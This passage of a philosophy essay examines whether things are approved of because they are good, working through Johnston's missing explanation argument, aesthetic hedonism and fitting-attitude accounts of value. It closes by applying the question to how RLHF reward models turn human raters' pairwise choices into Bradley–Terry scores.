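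This problem is less pressing for colour, because there is some hope that a theory of light and vision will show what all red things have in common. For the account to work for essays, we would need a similar discovery, perhaps that all the merits of essays help readers to understand something.

### Why no property does everything

The publisher says that the manuscript is disposed to win readers over because it is good. This is a substantial explanation only if goodness is distinct from the disposition and we can learn from experience that goodness produces it. Anyone who says that being good consists in being disposed to win approval denies that the two are distinct. If goodness is the role property, the publisher can say only that something in the manuscript is responsible for the disposition. The causal base does allow a substantial explanation, but only because it makes goodness independent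 of approval. No other candidate could provide such an explanation while keeping goodness fully dependent on approval, because the explanation requires goodness to be distinct from the disposition, and full dependence rules that out.

What a theorist should give up depends on why they wanted a response-dependent account. Lewis wanted to reduce facts about value to facts about our psychology, and program explanation is enough for that. He can say that we value friendship on some occasion because it is valuable, meaning that something about friendship leads us to value it, and hold that the causes are companionship and trust. McDowell compares our awareness of value with perception, so program explanation is not enough for him. He needs either McKitrick's view that dispositions are causes, or a goodness that exists independently of our responses.

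In *Response-Dependence Theories*, Pettit recommends his own theory to people who want to keep most of common sense and the dispositional theory to people who are willing to revise it. That advice is reasonable for colour, but common sense about value gives us reasons both for and against choosing the causal base. We want cruelty to stay bad whatever people come to feel about it, which favours the causal base. But we also want to recognise new kinds of merit, which is hard to do with a list of the features we have admired so far.

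## Whether things are approved of because they are good

If people do not approve of things because they are good, a defender of response-dependence does not need to show that goodness can cause approval. The matching claim about colour, that things look red because they are red, is hard to give up because we take ourselves to see colours. Although "I like it because it is good" sounds just as natural, people can mean several things by it, and only one of them helps Johnston.

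### Three senses of "because it is good"

Suppose that Nora, who belongs to the reading group, says that she likes the essay because it is good. She could be talking about any of these:

- A cause: the essay's being good helped to bring about her liking.
- Her reason: its being good is what she likes it for, and what she would mention if someone asked what she saw in it.
- A justification: its being good makes it worth liking, whether or not anyone likes it.

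If Nora likes the essay only because a friend wrote it, it may still be worth liking, but its goodness neither caused her liking nor was her reason for it. If the essay is poor but its confident tone leads her to think it is good, she may like it for the goodness she thinks it has, but that goodness can't have caused her liking because the essay lacks it. A cause also need not be a reason, since the rhythm of the sentences may cause a reader to like an essay without her noticing the rhythm.

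Colour leaves less room for confusion. Nora does not have a reason for which the tomato looks red to her, and nobody thinks that the tomato deserves to look red. When she says that it looks red because it is red, she is almost certainly giving a cause.

Johnston's second premise requires a true empirical explanation of why things are disposed to produce the response. A justification is not such an explanation, because an essay could be worth liking and never win anyone over. If "good" is replaced with the disposition to win approval, the justification becomes "The essay is worth approving of because it is disposed to win the approval of informed readers". This may be a poor account of the essay's merits, but it does not have the form "p because p".

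Nora's reason is at least an empirical matter, since we can ask her. The equation gives us "Nora likes the essay for the reason that it is disposed to win the approval of informed readers". This makes her sound like a follower of fashion, but such people exist, so the statement makes sense. It may well be false of Nora even if the equation is true, because people can think one thing without thinking an equivalent one. For example, someone who picks out a metal plate for its equal sides may never have thought about its angles.

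Even if we consider all informed readers together, their reason for approving could be that informed readers are disposed to approve. Similarly, shopkeepers accept banknotes because other shopkeepers are disposed to accept them. It would be depressing if readers approved for this reason, but we would have to investigate to rule it out.

So Johnston needs the causal sense, on which the essay's goodness helps cause readers to be disposed to approve of it. People readily say "because it is good", but this supports the causal reading less than a similar remark about colour would, because they could mean their reasons for approving or the essay's merits.

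### Feelings that disclose value

*The Authority of Affect* (Johnston 2001) makes the best case for the causal claim. By "affect" Johnston means, roughly, the feeling of being drawn to something or repelled by it. Such feelings can move us to act, but he thinks they also have authority, in that they can make an action seem fitting to the person who does it. He adapts an example from Warren Quinn to show what an action is like when it doesn't seem fitting in this way. A man has a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, though he doesn't want to open any doors and doesn't enjoy the feel of the knobs. The urge may well get him to turn them, but he cannot see any point in doing so.

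One might say that the man's behaviour puzzles him because he does not want to have the urge. This would fit Lewis's account of valuing as desiring to desire. Johnston replies with two further cases. An addict who spends his life playing chess online wishes he did not want to play, but he sees clearly what draws him to the game. Another man has a recurrent urge to shout obscenities in department meetings and comes to welcome it, because it makes him seem unpredictable and not to be trifled with. He now wants to have the urge, but the shouting itself may still seem pointless to him. The examples suggest that desiring to desire something differs from seeing its appeal, though Lewis could accept this and still hold that the addict does not value chess.

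Johnston's explanation is that affect can disclose value. He imagines planning a garden and picturing cherry laurels next to rhododendrons. Someone who cares about gardens may feel a slight revulsion at the picture, and through this feeling notice that the two would clash garishly. The clash would be a feature of the layout and would make the gardener's judgment true. People who care nothing about gardens could picture the same shrubs accurately and miss the clash. In Johnston's view, the feeling reveals a value that is "there anyway".

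If he is right, a thing's value comes before our response and can help to explain it. In a note, Johnston connects this with the missing explanation argument by applying its second premise to value. He says that if values are dispositions to affect us, we cannot explain our tendency to sense them in the obvious way, by appeal to the values themselves.

However, the examples are mostly about reasons. The man at the door lacks a reason that he can recognise, but his case is little evidence of what causes desires that do make sense to us. Johnston claims less about causes. He discusses the suggestion that our ancestors came to feel disgust at waste and rotting carcasses because those who felt it caught fewer infections. On this story, nothing was disgusting before anyone felt disgust. Johnston answers that another story has just as much empirical content, namely that our ancestors did better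 because they were attuned to what was disgusting anyway, which included infectious carcasses.

He also considers the objection that we have no reason to believe in values because we don't need them to explain our responses. He replies that the objection relies on too strict a principle, which would leave us believing only in whatever is most fundamental in explanations. He does not claim that we need values to explain our responses. This is a fair defence of believing in values, but the missing explanation argument needs an empirical explanation in which value helps to explain our responses. If the infection explanation accounts for our disgust equally well, the evidence does not give us one.

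### Whether judgment and pleasure are enough

Wedgwood replied that rival views might account for Johnston's starting points equally well. Speaks (2006), citing Wedgwood, suggests how this could work in *Johnston on perception of values*, a set of teaching notes. Perhaps a desire makes sense to us when we judge its object to be good and also take pleasure in it, and the man at the door does neither.

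Johnston considers judgment and pleasure separately and rejects each. He describes forcing himself to eat a protein bar to put on weight. He judges that eating it would be good in some respect, but finds the taste so unappealing that he wonders what he is doing. A lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time may believe that the course is worthwhile and still find the performance hollow. Both cases involve judgment without pleasure, so neither counts against an account that requires the two together.

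A starving man who bolts down cheap cakes is a harder case. He enjoys the relief and no doubt judges that it is good to eat, but Johnston thinks he may find what he is doing somewhat absurd, because nothing about the cakes appeals to him. To handle this case, the account must specify which kind of pleasure it requires. Matthen's *Constructing Aesthetic Value* distinguishes the pleasure of relief from the pleasure that accompanies an activity and keeps it going. Stale bread can relieve hunger, but we are unlikely to savour it. The account can then say that a desire makes full sense to us when we judge its object to be good and take the second kind of pleasure in engaging with it.

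This explains Johnston's cases without assuming that the value was there before the response. It does not show that he is wrong, because one can still ask why enjoying a thing should make our pursuit of it seem fitting. Johnston answers that we have sensed the thing's value. Speaks asks, in effect, why a feeling that represents nothing could not also make the pursuit seem fitting, and Johnston's examples do not settle this.

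### Hemlock tea and beautiful music

Johnston also argues that no dispositional account can describe the response correctly. Suppose a scene is beautiful if and only if it is disposed to appear beautiful to us. If the appearance presents us with the scene's beauty, then beauty is a disposition to present beauty, and the property is an ingredient of itself. Johnston thinks this is incoherent. Judgment equations face a similar difficulty because they use "good" on both sides.

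Carman (2009), in *What's Really Disgusting*, a thesis that defends dispositional accounts, reports Wedgwood's answer. Circularity would be a problem if the account were meant to give the essential structure of the property, but the account need not do that. Carman adds that a circular account can still show how a property and our experience of it are connected. This is a good answer for someone with modest aims, but it does not help anyone who holds that being good *consists in* being disposed to draw a response, because that is a claim about what the property is.

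The alternative is to treat the response as a mere feeling, which does not present the scene as having any value. Johnston objects that we do not treat beauty like a power to cause feelings. If hemlock tea gave you pleasant hallucinations but did nothing for your friends, you would conclude that it was pleasantly hallucinogenic for you. You would not tell them to pay closer attention to the tea. If a piece of music seems beautiful to you but leaves your friends cold, you might decide that you were in a sentimental mood, or that they are missing something, but you would not normally conclude only that it is beautiful for you.

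Part of the contrast disappears if we specify whose responses count. Our equation for essays concerns how informed readers respond, so if Nora loves the essay and another member is bored, they can disagree about whether it is good. One of them may be wrong about how informed readers would respond, perhaps because the bored member read it too quickly. But this does not yet explain why it makes sense to say "look again".

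Matthen thinks that a work's aesthetic merit consists in its capacity to give a certain kind of pleasure to people who engage with it. As a teenager, he learned that classical European painters divide a landscape into foreground, middle ground and background. He began to look at paintings this way, and the pleasure he got from it reinforced the habit, until he could spend a quarter of an hour absorbed in a painting that had not interested him before. Attention affects what a painting does to us in a way that it doesn't affect what tea does to us. We can therefore tell people to look again even if the painting's merit is only a power to please those who look in the right way.

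Another of Johnston's objections is harder to answer. When we hear Yo-Yo Ma play and judge that his tone is ravishing, we do not seem to be guessing about other listeners. Yet if we are attributing to the tone a power to affect listeners in general, we are generalising from our own response alone. A defender can reply that we also judge colours from our own experience, and that this is reasonable because normal eyesight varies so little. But responses to music and essays vary much more. Either our judgments about them are less secure than they feel, or they are not about a power to affect people.

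Carman instead says the claim that something is disgusting needs the qualification "to me". She thinks this blocks the missing explanation argument, because people differ so much that no a priori equation holds for all normal people. But the qualification helps no more than Railton's relativity to populations did. If being disgusting to Carman is being disposed to disgust her, then carcasses are not disposed to disgust her *because* they are disgusting to her.

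### The power to please

Philosophers of art have argued about whether works please us because they are good. In *On Liking Aesthetic Value*, Gorodeisky (2019) says that Euthyphro would be as confused about aesthetic value as he was about piety. She thinks that good works merit our pleasure because they are good, and she rejects aesthetic hedonism, the view that works are valuable because of their power to please. She compares good works to virtuous actions as Aristotle saw them, which please virtuous people but are not good for that reason.

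Her "because" is about justification. She does not claim that good works are disposed to please people, and she says that even in normal conditions people may fail to feel the pleasure that a work merits. So one could accept her whole account of merit without accepting Johnston's second premise. Even if the missing explanation argument fails, her objections to hedonism suggest that value cannot be a power to please.

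One of them concerns disagreement. If you like oatmeal and I don't, neither of us has made a mistake. But if we disagree about Gustave Caillebotte's painting *The Floor Scrapers*, Gorodeisky thinks that in many such cases one of us is wrong. She doubts that Matthen can explain this. In her example, one reader enjoys *Pride and Prejudice* for its perceptiveness, and another enjoys it because Elizabeth Bennet reminds him of his daughter. The second reader has no false beliefs about the novel, but he is not responding to what makes it good.

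Matthen can answer this example. He holds that aesthetic pleasure has to come from engaging with the work itself, so he excludes the pleasure someone might take in a piece of music out of pride in their own expertise. The father's pleasure in his daughter's good qualities seems irrelevant for the same reason. But Matthen admits that it is not always clear where engagement with the work ends. He imagines Hélène, who sees a marvellous display of colours whenever she hears Mozart but gets much less from Bach. He leaves open whether she would be right to value Mozart more.

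Gorodeisky also uses Susan Wolf's example of the Dutch painter Gerrit Dou. If Dou had become a scientist and people had admired some other painter's work instead, perhaps nobody would have been worse off. Wolf concludes that Dou's paintings could be great even if they never benefited anyone. This is a problem for anyone who measures a painting's value by the good it does, but less of a problem for Matthen, who says that merit rests on the capacity to give pleasure and not on the pleasure people actually get.

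Another objection comes from James Shelley, who with Michael Watkins published a critique of response-dependence about aesthetic value in 2012. Gorodeisky thinks Shelley has shown that hedonists cannot explain what is wrong with liking a work more than it merits. A hedonist can say that such a person enjoys the work more than informed people would, but this only shows that the person is unusual. If pleasure is what makes art worth having, it is hard to see why anyone should want less pleasure. This objection seems stronger than the one about Dou, because replacing actual pleasure with a capacity for pleasure does not answer it.

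None of these objections concerns what causes our pleasure. *Aesthetic Pleasure Explained*, which treats beauty as an irreducible value, does try to explain why beauty pleases. It identifies aesthetic pleasure with the experience of something's appearing beautiful, so we cannot have one without the other. Even if this is right, it leaves open whether things appear beautiful to us because they are beautiful. And if the appearance and the pleasure are the same experience, we cannot use either to explain the other.

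### What value adds to an explanation of agreement

In one place Gorodeisky does make a claim about how our responses come about. Matthen quotes her as saying that the best and simplest explanation of aesthetic agreement appeals to whether each of us responds properly to the value of the work. This is close to what Johnston needs. If Nora and the rest of the group all like the essay, its value would explain why their responses match.

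Matthen removes the reference to value from her explanation and accepts that what is left is trivial: "we agree because we agree". But he asks what objective value would add, since we can explain the agreement by features of the work, together with the similar psychology and shared culture of the people who enjoy it. He does not think he has to choose between saying that *Las Meninas* pleases us because it is apt to please and saying that it pleases us because it is beautiful. Investigation should tell us which of its other features suit people like us, and why.

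Matthen believes his view also handles disagreement better. Some people love the *Moonlight Sonata* and others love "Roll Over Beethoven". He says an objectivist has to say that one of the pieces lacks value or that one group of listeners is mistaken, whereas he can say that each group has learned to enjoy different things. But Gorodeisky thinks that an album by the Velvet Underground may merit everyone's pleasure, even though someone brought up strictly on classical music has good reason not to spend years learning to like it. Such a person need not be mistaken about the album. So differences in taste do not favour either side very much.

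Agreement would more clearly favour value as the explanation if people with very different training and psychology kept converging on the same works, because they would have less in common that could explain it. Matthen sees no evidence of universal standards of this sort. Gorodeisky herself holds that a work's value depends on features such as its pace, rhythm and wit. If those features and the audience's psychology explain the agreement, she can say that the work also has value, but she has not yet shown that its value adds anything to the explanation.

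### Approving of the essay because it is clear

A defender of response-dependence can therefore reject Johnston's second premise in the case of value. On this view, informed readers are disposed to approve of the essay because its argument is clear and its examples are well chosen, and its goodness is not a further cause. When the publisher says that the manuscript will win readers over because it is good, the publisher is either recommending it or promising that there is something in it to like.

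We can explain people's approval of an essay by its clarity without circularity, even if "clear" and "well chosen" are both words of praise. A clear essay is roughly one that is easy to understand, and people can understand an essay without approving of it. "Well chosen" is more of a problem, and we would need to replace it with a plainer description, such as that each example illustrates one step of the argument and concerns something readers already know about.

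A case Matthen discusses illustrates such an explanation. Haydn typically repeats his main idea with slight changes where other composers would introduce a second theme. This helps explain why listeners hear his music as unified, and they enjoy the unity. Matthen points out that each step depends on the listeners. People from another musical tradition might not consider the changes slight, hear the repetition as a source of unity, or find unity pleasing. The explanation gets from the notes to the listeners' pleasure without assuming that the music is good.

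The view can still distinguish approving of an essay on its merits from approving of it because the author is famous, as long as the equation requires that readers not know who wrote the essay. Johnston observes that when we explain away someone's admiration in everyday life, we normally assume that other admiration is not illusory. A defender can keep that contrast, because only some approvals come from features that would lead informed readers to approve in the right conditions.

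Defenders of response-dependence can, in one respect, deny that goodness causes approval more easily than their opponents can. If goodness is independent of our responses and does not influence them, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the features we respond to are so often the ones that make things good. On a response-dependent account this is no coincidence, because those features make a thing good by disposing us to approve of it.

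Johnston worries, on moral grounds, that if we think of value as a power to please us, we will come to treat other people and things as sources of agreeable experiences. He quotes Proust's narrator, who proposes to replace the thought that a former lover was very sweet with the thought that he enjoyed kissing her. He also quotes the philosopher Martin Buber, who as a boy loved to stroke a certain horse. One day Buber noticed how much fun the stroking was and became conscious of his own hand. The next day the horse did not raise its head to him, and he felt judged.

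This would be a good objection to telling Nora that she should like the essay for its power to please readers like her. But if she likes it for its argument and examples, she is attending to the essay and doesn't have to think about anyone's pleasure, even if a philosopher would mention readers' responses in saying what makes the essay good.

The main loss is the idea that our feelings detect goodness as a thermometer detects temperature. McDowell, and Johnston in 2001, could not accept this loss, but Matthen never relied on the idea. The publisher would also have to give up one reading of "because it is good", but could still use the phrase to give a reader's reason for approving of the essay or to say that the essay is worth approving of.

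A dispositional account has more difficulty preserving the justifying sense than this suggests. We can sensibly say that the essay is worth approving of because it is clear. But if we ask why clarity is a merit and having a famous author is not, the account can only say that informed readers are disposed to approve of clarity, even when they do not know who the author is. That doesn't establish whether those readers would be right to approve, so some philosophers define the good as what merits approval rather than what receives it.

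## Accounts that define value by fitting responses

Readers sometimes approve of an essay that does not deserve it or fail to approve of one that does. Many philosophers who tie value to our responses therefore hold that to be good is to merit approval, whether or not anyone approves. On this view, called a fitting-attitude account of value, approval is a fitting response to a good essay.

The account's best examples are words that name a response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, a lovable person is one who merits love, not merely one whom people do or could love. Likewise, an admirable person is one who merits admiration. Franz Brentano proposed a view of this kind in 1889, and T. M. Scanlon revived interest in it in 1998. More ambitious versions extend the pattern to plain goodness, although "good" does not name any response.

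Meriting a response must be different from there being some reason to have it. In an example adapted from Roger Crisp, a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. You seem to have an excellent reason to value the mud, but it is still worthless. Many defenders of the account say that the threat might make it wise to value the mud but cannot make it fitting. Some critics reply that they do not understand what "fitting" means here.

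Lewis's ideal conditions, by contrast, are psychological, so we could check whether someone meets them without judging what anything merits. A fitting-attitude account therefore loses some of the economy that attracted Lewis, unless its defenders can also explain merit in psychological terms.

### Replacing "good" with "merits approval"

Suppose it is a priori and necessary that an essay is good if and only if it merits approval. We can then make the replacement that caused trouble for dispositional accounts:

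- The essay is disposed to win the approval of informed readers because it merits approval.
- The reading group approved of the essay on Tuesday because it merits approval.

Neither statement has the form "p because p". An essay might merit approval and still bore everyone who picked it up, so the publisher's general claim could be false. On this kind of account, goodness is therefore distinct from the disposition, a distinction the publisher needed and dispositional accounts could not provide.

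Neither statement is true just because it makes sense. The clear argument and the well-chosen examples may be the only causes of readers' approval, as they may be on other accounts of value. But the defender can at least say that readers notice the clear argument, see that it merits approval and approve for that reason.

This defence works only if merit is more than a disposition. If "merits approval" just means "would win the approval of informed readers", the publisher is back to saying that the essay is disposed to win their approval because it would win their approval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fitting-attitude account becomes a subjectivist one if we can explain its normative part in naturalistic terms. Not every such explanation would bring back Johnston's problem, but the dispositional one, which is the most obvious, does.

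A similar problem affects the justifying sense of "because". Many people would say that the essay merits approval because it is good. On a fitting-attitude account, this means that it merits approval because it merits approval. Johnston's substitution principle does not apply here, since the claim is not an empirical explanation, but an explanation is still missing.

Scanlon, who states his view in terms of reasons, accepts this loss. He holds that goodness gives us no reason of its own to value a thing. The thing's other features give us the reasons, and to call it good is to say that it has such features. Philosophers call this "passing the buck" from goodness to those features. So the essay merits approval because its argument is clear, and to be good is to have features that merit approval. Scanlon can also say that readers who admire an essay for its famous author are making a mistake,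 even if all informed readers make it. A dispositional account could not say this, but we can still ask why clarity merits approval and fame does not.

### The explanatory objection

Orsi and Garcia (2021), in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*, argue that the answer to such questions counts against the account. In slightly simplified form, their argument is:

1. If being good is the same property as meriting a positive attitude, or reduces to it, then any fact that explains why a thing merits the attitude also explains why the thing is good. (The same goes for being bad and negative attitudes.)
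2. Some facts that explain why things merit attitudes do not explain why those things are good or bad.
3. So being good is neither the same property as meriting a positive attitude nor reducible to it.

They support premise 2 by comparing what we need to mention in each explanation. A glove fits a hand because of the shapes of both. Similarly, an original painting merits admiration and not anger, and the painting's originality cannot explain this by itself. We also have to say something about the two attitudes, perhaps that admiring a thing disposes people to protect it, whereas anger disposes them to do the opposite. Kind people merit respect and not amusement, and to explain this we also have to say what respect and amusement are like.

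To explain why an act of deliberate cruelty merits resentment, we would mention both the suffering that the person set out to cause and what sort of attitude resentment is. But the suffering and the intention seem to be enough to explain why the act is bad. It would be strange to add that the act is bad partly because of what resentment is like. Orsi and Garcia make the same point about pain. Aversion is a fitting response to pain, but the nature of aversion seems to have nothing to do with why pain is bad.

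This objection is about what makes things good or bad, whereas Johnston's is about what causes people to approve of them, so it would apply even to an essay that nobody reads. Replacing "is bad" with "merits resentment" doesn't produce a solecism either. "The act is bad because it is cruel" becomes "the act merits resentment because it is cruel", which is true but, if Orsi and Garcia are right, leaves out part of the explanation. A defender therefore cannot answer them by repeating that merit is not a disposition.

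Premise 1 is fairly secure. Orsi and Garcia are concerned with the facts that make something have a property, not with explanations of words. In that sense, whatever makes someone an unmarried man also makes him a bachelor. So "He is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man" is not a counterexample, even though his being an unmarried man does not explain why he is an unmarried man.

### Why goodness and merit go together

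Even if goodness and meriting approval are different properties with different explanations, a thing can be good exactly when it merits approval, because the explanations overlap. For example, the features that make an act bad also help make resentment fitting, as the shape of a hand helps make a glove fit. The rest of the explanation is the nature of resentment, which is the same for every act. So any act with those features is both bad and a fitting object of resentment.

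This removes some of the mystery, but it assumes that the features that make acts bad are also the ones that make resentment fitting. If being bad and meriting resentment are different things, we can ask why the same features should produce both. A fitting-attitude theorist can simply answer that making an act bad just is making it merit an attitude like resentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as an advantage over views on which neither value nor fittingness explains the other, since these views seem to leave the connection unexplained.

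Philosophers also disagree about whether value and fitting responses always go together. Krister Bykvist imagines a world where there are happy egrets but never anyone able to value their happiness. Their happiness still seems good. A common reply is that it is fitting for us to value the egrets' happiness when we think about that world.

Achs and Na'aman give other apparent exceptions in *The Subtleties of Fit*. Rose reads in the newspaper that Ivy, a stranger, has won an award. Ivy's achievement is worthy of pride, but not of Rose's pride. Jasmine laughs at an amusing remark over lunch and is still laughing heartily a month later, when her amusement is no longer fitting. Achs and Na'aman conclude that a valuable thing merits the matching response only from some people, in some ways and at some times, so some considerations affect whether a response is fitting without affecting whether its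 object has value.

A defender can accept most of this by saying that a good thing is one that merits approval from someone, at some time, in some form. Facts about Rose then help settle who should be proud of the award, but not whether it is worthy of pride. This does not answer Orsi and Garcia's argument, because the nature of pride still helps explain why it is fitting for anyone to be proud.

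### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the nature of an attitude does not help make it fitting. Jonas Olson holds that only the valuable object helps explain why an attitude is fitting. One could argue for this on the grounds that whatever makes an attitude fitting is a reason to have it, and the nature of admiration is not a reason to admire a painting. Orsi and Garcia answer that rain makes it fitting to believe that it is raining, but the rain is not evidence for itself, so it is at least doubtful that it gives us a reason for the belief. If this is right, something can make an attitude fitting without being a reason for it.

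Another reply is that the nature of an attitude helps explain value indirectly. This reply relies on Jonathan Dancy's distinction between what makes something the case and what enables it. Perhaps a joke is funny only when the person it mocks is in the room. The joke's wit makes it funny, and the person's presence enables the wit to do so. In the same way, the nature of resentment might enable cruelty to make an act bad, without being one of the things that are bad about the act.

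Orsi and Garcia object that claims about enabling, like the claim about the joke, are usually controversial judgments of value. An account of what value is should not commit us to a view about which things have it. Defenders have answered that the two cases differ. The nature of admiration settles what it is to be admirable, and we can accept this whatever we think about which paintings are admirable. This answer seems right, at least for "admirable".

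This reply leads to a further difficulty, however. On this reply, the nature of resentment helps make resentment fitting but only enables the act to be bad. If being bad is the same as meriting resentment, it is hard to see how the nature of resentment could play a different role in each. Similarly, if facts about our eyes helped make tomatoes look red to us but only enabled them to be red, we would have reason to doubt that being red is the same as looking red.

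The defender could say instead that the nature of the attitude is an enabler in both cases. This is an odd view of fit, since a foot and a shoe contribute equally to fitting each other, whereas trimming one's toenails might enable them to fit. Still, few of us have firm intuitions about which facts make a response fitting and which only enable it, so it may be reasonable for the defender to accept this oddity.

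Attitudes may also be relevant to badness even when our explanations of it leave them out. A chemist explaining why arsenic is poisonous may mention only arsenic. But to be poisonous is to be apt to harm living things, so a full explanation would also have to mention how their bodies work. We may likewise leave attitudes out of our explanations of badness because their role is too obvious to mention. Orsi and Garcia deny this, because they think the nature of aversion is irrelevant to why pain is bad.

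Attitudes may seem irrelevant partly because we think cruelty would still be bad if everyone came to approve of it. This is a serious problem for many dispositional accounts, but a fitting-attitude theorist can agree that cruelty would still be bad. The account ties badness to the kind of attitude resentment is, which does not change when people stop resenting cruelty, so cruelty would still merit resentment. The example therefore gives no reason to separate badness from merit. Orsi and Garcia have to rely on the bare intuition that the nature of resentment has no place in the explanation, which is weaker support than the example first seems to provide.

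A more cautious defender could apply the account only to values named after a response, such as being admirable or enviable. Daniel Jacobson finds it plausible that some values depend on responses in this way while others, perhaps including moral worth, do not. Orsi and Garcia reply that "admirable" means "meriting admiration", so an account restricted to such words would add little to their dictionary definitions.

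The restriction might be less of a problem for essays. An essay can be good as an essay without being good, full stop, just as a bomb can be good as a bomb. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way suggest, as a first attempt, that a thing is good of its kind when valuing it is fitting for anyone who fittingly wants a thing of that kind. This account includes a possible responder from the start, and it seems less strange that what such a person wants and values helps explain why an essay is a good one. Orsi and Garcia direct their objection mainly at accounts of what it is to be good, full stop, rather than good of a kind.

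### Whether we notice value before we respond to it

A separate dispute is about what happens in people's minds. Müller (2021), in *In Defense of the Content-Priority View of Emotion*, argues that we feel emotions in light of values we are already aware of. In one example, Mary is afraid of a dog because it is dangerous. He takes this to give her reason for being afraid, and she cannot be afraid for a reason that has not registered with her. So she must be aware of the danger, or of what she takes to be danger, before she feels fear. Mere causes do not require awareness, since sunlight burns our skin whether or not we notice the sunlight.

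Müller argues that the dog's aggressiveness and sharp teeth are reasons for Mary to fear it only because they make it dangerous. He rejects the view that these features alone are her reason, since someone who relies on the dog to guard a house could be pleased about them.

Müller's position conflicts with Johnston's 2001 view that feelings can disclose value. If Müller is right, Johnston's gardener must have been aware that the shrubs would clash before feeling revulsion at them.

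Jonathan Mitchell objects that some emotions seem to come too fast for this, as when a car bears down on us and we feel terror at once. Müller replies that we may simply fail to notice the earlier awareness. Afterwards, we can find out what frightened us by imagining the car as slower or further away. This could well show that the car's speed and closeness mattered, but it is less clear that it shows we were aware of them as a danger before we were afraid.

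Müller also agrees with Ronald de Sousa that explanations like "she is afraid because it is dangerous" seem trivial but are perfectly proper. He compares them with "she thanked him because he had done something that benefited her". Thanking someone is by its nature a response to a benefit, or to what one takes to be a benefit, so the explanation tells us little, but it can be true. "They approve because it is good" may sound empty for the same reason. If so, it sounds empty because of what approval is, and would do so even if goodness were entirely independent of us. We should therefore be careful about treating the emptiness as a sign that someone has defined goodness in terms of approval.

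In his doctoral thesis, *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin (2025) tentatively suggests that emotions respond to an earlier awareness of value, since beliefs and perceptions can already present a thing as dangerous or offensive. He does not conclude that value therefore comes before fittingness, and he favours the fitting-attitude account. He thinks this account rules out the view that an emotion is fitting because it accurately represents the value of its object. On that view, fear of a dog is fitting because the dog is fearsome, whereas on a fitting-attitude account the dog is fearsome because fear of it is fitting.

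Pál-Wallin can consistently hold both positions, because we need not notice things in their order of determination. Mary might realise that the dog merits fear before she feels any. She would then be aware of its fearsomeness before she was afraid, even if being fearsome consists in meriting fear. So Müller's claim that the awareness comes first does not refute the fitting-attitude account.

His claim about the dog's teeth is a greater threat. If the teeth are a reason for fear only because of the danger, then a value seems to supply the reason, and Scanlon was wrong to pass the buck to other features. A defender can reply by citing plainer facts. The dog is likely to bite Mary, while the householder expects it to bite only burglars, and this seems enough to make fear fitting for Mary and contentment fitting for the householder. The reply is convincing for danger, which is not much more than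 a likelihood of harm.

It is harder to apply to the essay, because a reader who approves of its clarity presumably considers clarity a merit, and "merit" is not a plainer word than "good". But considering clarity a merit may just be thinking that it makes approval fitting. A reader can think this before approving of the essay, and the thought does not require any goodness beyond the fittingness of approval.

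## What a reward model's score explains about its raters

Companies that train language models often use people's choices to measure how good an answer is. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. The engineers then train the language model further so that it is more likely to produce answers with high scores. They use the score as a measure of quality, although they trained the reward model only to predict approval. Anyone who thinks that an answer's quality is nothing more than the approval the score predicts holds a response-dependent account of quality. We can therefore try Johnston's argument on reward models, although he did not have them in mind.

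### How choices become scores

Suppose a rater reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks A. The record usually contains the question, the answers and the choice, but not the rater's reasons. Most reward models turn such records into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. (This Bradley is not the philosopher who defends functionalism.) As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect these strengths imperfectly. In terms of scores, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is:

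σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here r(A) is A's score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win 73 times in 100. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if B is ahead by 1, A's chance falls to 0.27.

To train a reward model, engineers typically modify a language model to score each answer with a single number, then adjust it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A choice given a probability of 0.73 has a penalty of 0.31, and one given 0.27 has a penalty of 1.31. Reducing the total penalty pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

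The choices do not fix the scores completely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that we could add a different amount to the scores for each question without changing any prediction. If an answer about cooking scores 7 and an answer about tax scores 2, we therefore can't conclude that the first is better. Nor does a score of 7 against 6 show that either answer is any good, since two terrible answers can differ by as much as two excellent ones. The corresponding basic equation has to be about "better" instead of "good":

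- A is better than B if and only if A is disposed to win against B with raters S in conditions C.

We still need to specify the raters and the conditions. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers commonly assume that A has a fixed probability of winning under an idealised process, and treat disagreement between raters as noise. Until someone describes that process, this assumption is a basic equation with unspecified conditions.

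### Three readings of a score

When A scores higher than B, we could take this in at least three ways:

- As evidence of quality: A has more of some quality that does not depend on approval, and raters tend to notice it.
- As a summary of a disposition: A tends to win against B with raters of a certain kind.
- As a stand-in for features: A has more of whatever features cause raters to choose an answer, such as accuracy or a friendly tone.

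The formula is the same on every reading, so we can't use it to decide which is right. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right reading depends on what the raters are judging, and calls this "effectively a metaethical question". The right dose of a medicine doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so raters who know about medicine provide evidence of an independent fact. But whether an expression is offensive depends on what some community believes or values, so raters can provide evidence of how that community responds.

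Coyne also describes cases in which reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter. In these cases, raters might act on the designers' behalf by applying their preferences, or they might have authority as a representative group that acts as a "mini-legislature". If they have authority, they need not be reporting anything. The system should give a certain answer because the raters chose it, much as, on Euthyphro's view, an act is holy because the gods love it. It would then be a mistake to explain the raters' choice by saying that the system should give that answer.

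Developers have held different views of the role of raters while using much the same method. Coyne quotes OpenAI researchers who said in 2022 that they were aligning their model to their own preferences, and who selected raters partly for agreeing with them. That year, Anthropic researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne thinks the Anthropic team treated raters as a source of evidence.

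### Whether preferences make an answer better or only indicate that it is

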